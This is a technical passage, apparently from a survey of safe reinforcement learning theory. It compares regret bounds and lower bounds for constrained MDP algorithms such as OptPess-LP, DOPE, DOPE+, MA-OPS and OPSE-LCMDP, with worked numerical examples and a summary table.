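Three successive algorithms keep every episode safe when rewards and costs are random. Each starts from a baseline policy with a known expected cost, uses high cost estimates to identify policies that are certainly safe, and plays the one with the highest estimated reward. As in OPB, they add a bonus to the reward estimates, here proportional to H/d, to compensate for good policies that the high cost estimates exclude. At first the estimates are so uncertain that even the baseline doesn't qualify as safe, so the learner plays the baseline until it does.

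The first of the three was OptPess-LP, which Liu and colleagues published in 2021 together with OptPess-PrimalDual. OptPess-LP's regret is of order H³·√(S³AT)/d. Most of the uncertainty comes from the transition probabilities, because a policy's cost depends on where its actions lead. After n visits to a state and action, OptPess-LP allows an error of about 1/√n in the probability of each possible next state. With 100 next states, these errors add up to about 100/√n.

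*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) uses intervals that are narrower for unlikely next states. If a next state has probability p, the error in its estimated probability is about √(p/n). For 100 equally likely next states, that is 0.1/√n each and 10/√n in total. The narrower intervals reduce the regret bound by a factor of √S, to H³·S√(AT)/d.

DOPE also assumes the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data, and Bura and colleagues credit the improvement to this optimism. The narrower intervals are a likelier explanation for the √S, since their comparison includes an older algorithm that lacks this optimism but has a bound that also grows like S√A. The optimism may still help in practice. In their simulations, including one of media streaming from a wireless base station, OptPess-LP kept using the baseline for so long that its regret kept growing linearly, while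 DOPE switched to other policies.

The third algorithm, DOPE+, has a regret bound of order H^2.5·S√(AT)/d. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) removes a factor of √H from DOPE's bound by accounting for how much the possible next states differ in future cost. An error in the transition probabilities is harmless if those states all have the same future cost. DOPE allows for a difference of up to H at every step, so the variances of future cost can add up to H³, or 8,000 for 20 steps. But these variances are parts of the variance of the episode's total cost, and that total lies between 0 and H. Yu and colleagues prove that the variances add up to at most 2H², or 800. The error depends on the square root of this sum, so the bound shrinks by a factor of order √H.

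They also found that DOPE's allowance for uncertainty can grow from one episode to the next, although part of DOPE's proof relies on the allowance never growing. Making the allowance slightly larger fixes the proof without changing the order of the bound.

In the running example, the three bounds are √T multiplied by about 18 million, 1.8 million and 400,000. The DOPE+ bound also has a term of order H⁵S³A/d², which is 16 trillion here. An episode's reward is at most 20, so the guarantee is uninformative for the first 800 billion episodes. Learning can be far faster in practice. On a problem with three states and 30 steps, Yu and colleagues measured lower regret for DOPE+ than for DOPE over 200,000 episodes, and neither algorithm violated the constraint.

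### A lower bound that includes the margin

Yu and colleagues compare their bound for DOPE+ with H^1.5·√(SAT), the lower bound for problems without a constraint. This lower bound also holds for constrained problems, because a constraint that every policy satisfies makes no difference. The DOPE+ bound is larger by a factor of H√S/d. In the published version of 2025, Yu and colleagues describe the gap as of order √S if d is of order H. For 100 states, 20 steps and d = 1, the factor is 20 × 10/1 = 200.

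Yu and colleagues attribute the H/d in this gap to the constraint, and point out that the hard problem has no constraint. This part of the gap therefore more likely comes from the choice of hard problem. The construction that Vaswani and colleagues used for sample complexity, reduced to a single step, is a better hard problem and confirms this.

Suppose a baseline action has reward 0 and cost 0.4, and the cost threshold is 0.5. Another 30 actions have reward 1 and cost 0.6, except that one of them may have cost 0.5986. If all 30 have cost 0.6, the best policy plays the baseline half of the time. If one has cost 0.5986, the best policy plays that action 50.35% of the time and the baseline the rest of the time. A learner plays a million rounds and always satisfies the constraint.

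1. If there is no exception, the learner plays at least one of the 30 actions no more than 33,333 times on average.
2. Let this be the action whose cost may be 0.5986. Each play has a divergence of about 0.000004 between the two cases, for a total of 0.136. By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability differs between them by more than 0.26.
3. If the action is in fact cheaper, the learner therefore plays it at most about 294,000 times on average, while the best policy plays it about 503,500 times.
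4. Each missing play loses 0.007 in reward, because the learner has to use the baseline more often to cover the higher cost of the other actions. The regret is at least about 1,460.

In general, this bound is of order √(AT)/ρ, so the factor of 1/ρ from the margin multiplies the factor of √A from the number of actions. The argument holds even if the learner knows the baseline's cost, the value of ρ and every reward.

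For states and steps, the multiplication follows from the lower bound on sample complexity under strict feasibility. Liu, Li and Yang turn regret bounds into sample bounds by averaging a learner's policies. The same step in reverse turns a lower bound on samples into a lower bound on regret.

1. Suppose every episode is safe and the regret is at most c√T. A random choice among the T policies is then safe too, and its reward is within c/√T of the best.
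2. This error falls to ε after c²/ε² episodes.
3. Returning a safe policy with error ε takes at least on the order of SAH⁵/(ρ²ε²) episodes, so c must be at least of order H^2.5·√(SA)/ρ.

Knowing a baseline from the start doesn't help the learner here. Resting has slack ρ in every version of the hard problems behind step 3, so knowing this doesn't reveal which version the learner faces.

The power of H is less certain than the rest because it depends on a brief conversion from discounted problems. The conversion is plausible, though. Each episode supplies H samples, which divides the number of episodes needed by H, but when transition probabilities change from step to step, the learner has H times as many of them to estimate.

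If the conversion holds, the gap for DOPE+ is √S when d = ρ. In the running example, it falls from 200 to 10. When d is smaller than ρ, the gap is larger by a factor of ρ/d. Running the search phase of MA-OPS first should remove this extra factor, because that phase finds a baseline with a slack of at least ρ/2.

### Where the last √S comes from

Researchers have removed the corresponding √S factor in problems without a constraint. The learner plans backwards from the last step, so the values it calculates for later steps don't depend on its transition estimates for the current step. It therefore only has to estimate the average of a fixed function over the next states, and the error in that average doesn't grow with the number of states.

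A limit on total cost breaks this independence. How much cost the learner can incur at a late step depends on how much it expects to incur at all the others, and therefore on every transition estimate. The proofs for OptPess-LP and DOPE therefore allow for the worst possible function of the next state. Liu, Li and Yang attribute the extra regret to these "loose decoupling steps". A second technique from ordinary problems also fails, because it requires a policy that is optimal from every later state onwards, and the best policy in a CMDP may not be.

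They solve this by restricting the penalty to a finite grid, as Vaswani and colleagues did with a simulator, so that the learner can plan backwards again. The learner also updates its transition estimates only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, which limits how many cases the proof must cover.

If violation of order √T is allowed, the regret is of order H^1.5·√(SAT), the same as without a constraint. Tightening the threshold enough to leave no net violation at the end of the run gives regret of order H^2.5·√(SAT)/ρ. This matches the lower bound from averaging, which requires only that the policies are safe on average.

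Their guarantees let safe episodes offset unsafe ones, so they don't remove the √S factor for a learner that must be safe in every episode. Judging by Liu, Li and Yang's diagnosis, the analysis is the more likely cause of this factor, but even they had to change the algorithm to remove it.

### Adversarial losses and several constraints

The regret bound for MA-OPS looks smaller than it is, because Zuo and Stradi count a state separately for every step at which it can occur. Their H²·S√(AT)/ρ becomes H³·S√(AT)/ρ when S counts each state once, as in the bounds above. In the running example, the bound is then 1.8 million times √T, which is √H times the bound for DOPE+. For 20 steps, MA-OPS has the smaller leading term when ρ is more than about 4.5 times d.

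Comparing a CMDP with a bandit requires dividing the margin ρ by H, so a CMDP can still be difficult when ρ is above 1. Zuo and Stradi point out that the normalised factor H/ρ is never below 1, so in these units 1/ρ² is worse than 1/ρ even when ρ is above 1.

MA-OPS must handle losses that an adversary chooses, which may account for part of the extra √H. Its analysis seems the more likely cause, because it bounds transition errors through the probabilities of visiting each state and doesn't use the variance argument behind DOPE+. This is an inference from comparing the proofs, and confirming it would take a new proof.

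MA-OPS also handles any number of constraints, and its leading term depends on that number only through logarithms. Each visit reveals the costs for all constraints, and the mixing rule has to satisfy only the most demanding one. In the running example with 100 million episodes and δ = 5%, going from one constraint to 100 raises the logarithm in the learning rate from about 40 to 45.

Adding constraints can still make learning much harder by lowering ρ. In the earlier example with two arms and two constraints, ρ is 0.1, but it would be 0.3 with either constraint alone. Adding the second constraint therefore triples √T/ρ.

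### When there are too many states to list

All of these bounds become useless if the number of states is huge. Kitamura and colleagues replace it with a number of features, D, by assuming that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in D known features of the state and action. Their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, keeps every episode safe under a single constraint, with regret of order

H⁴·√(D⁵T)/d + D³H⁴/d².

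The algorithm picks actions by a score that combines a high estimate of reward with λ times a cautious estimate of safety. A larger λ makes the policy safer, so the algorithm can search for the smallest λ whose policy certainly satisfies the constraint, halving the range at each step. If even the largest permitted λ fails, it plays the baseline. This happens only while the baseline's cost is uncertain, which limits it to order D³H⁴/d² episodes, up to a logarithmic factor. The computing time doesn't grow with the number of states. With several constraints, λ would be a list of numbers and the halving search would no longer work.

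Without the constraint, the regret bound would be of order H²·√(D³T). The constraint multiplies this bound by DH²/d, which is 4,000 for ten features (D = 10), 20 steps (H = 20) and d = 1. Kitamura and colleagues think an improvement may be possible, but say that a formal lower bound for this setting is needed to judge the powers of D and H in their bound.

The bounds above supply part of one. A CMDP with finitely many states is a linear one with a feature for every pair of state and action, so D = SA, and the averaging argument gives order H^2.5·√(DT)/ρ. That leaves a factor of H^1.5·D² when d = ρ, or about 9,000 in the example. Kitamura and colleagues also left open whether the 1/d in front of √T is necessary. It is when d = ρ, since the three-action problem needs only three features. (Their learner knows the costs, but the same uncertainty can sit in the transition probabilities instead.)

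The known rates are slower if the learner must also discover the features. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) allows violations and bounds both regret and violation by order H³D²A^1.5·T^(3/4)/ρ. After a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. Each round uses 2H + 1 episodes, or 41 for 20 steps, and the bounds don't count regret or violation in the auxiliary episodes.

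### The remaining gaps

The table compares the terms that grow with T. The lower bounds with H^2.5 rely on the conversion from discounted problems. The numbers in brackets are for 20 steps and either 100 states or ten features.

| Setting | Best upper bound | Best lower bound | Remaining factor | Likelier cause, and whose judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of order √T allowed | H^1.5·√(SAT) | H^1.5·√(SAT) | None | |
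| No net violation over the run | H^2.5·√(SAT)/ρ | H^2.5·√(SAT)/ρ | None | |
| Every episode safe, random rewards | H^2.5·S√(AT)/d | H^2.5·√(SAT)/ρ | √S if d = ρ (10) | Analysis, according to Liu, Li and Yang |
| Every episode safe, adversarial losses | H³·S√(AT)/ρ | H^2.5·√(SAT)/ρ | √(HS) (45) | Analysis, inferred from the proofs for DOPE+ and MA-OPS |
| Every episode safe, D known features | H⁴·√(D⁵T)/d | H^2.5·√(DT)/ρ | H^1.5·D² if d = ρ (9,000) | Undecided; Kitamura and colleagues want a lower bound first |
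| Unknown features, violation allowed | H³D²A^1.5·T^(3/4)/ρ | √T | At least T^(1/4) | Undecided; *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* calls the best rate open |

For limits on every step, Zuo and colleagues have a gap of H√S in the cost of identifying unsafe actions.

The one-off terms are much further apart. MA-OPS has a one-off term of order H⁵S³A/(dρ), while the lower bound of 1/(dρ) comes from a problem with three actions, so it can't show how much of the factor H⁵S³A is necessary. That factor is 16 trillion in the running example. For problems without a constraint, Liu, Li and Yang report that an algorithm already achieves both the best possible regret and the best possible one-off term.
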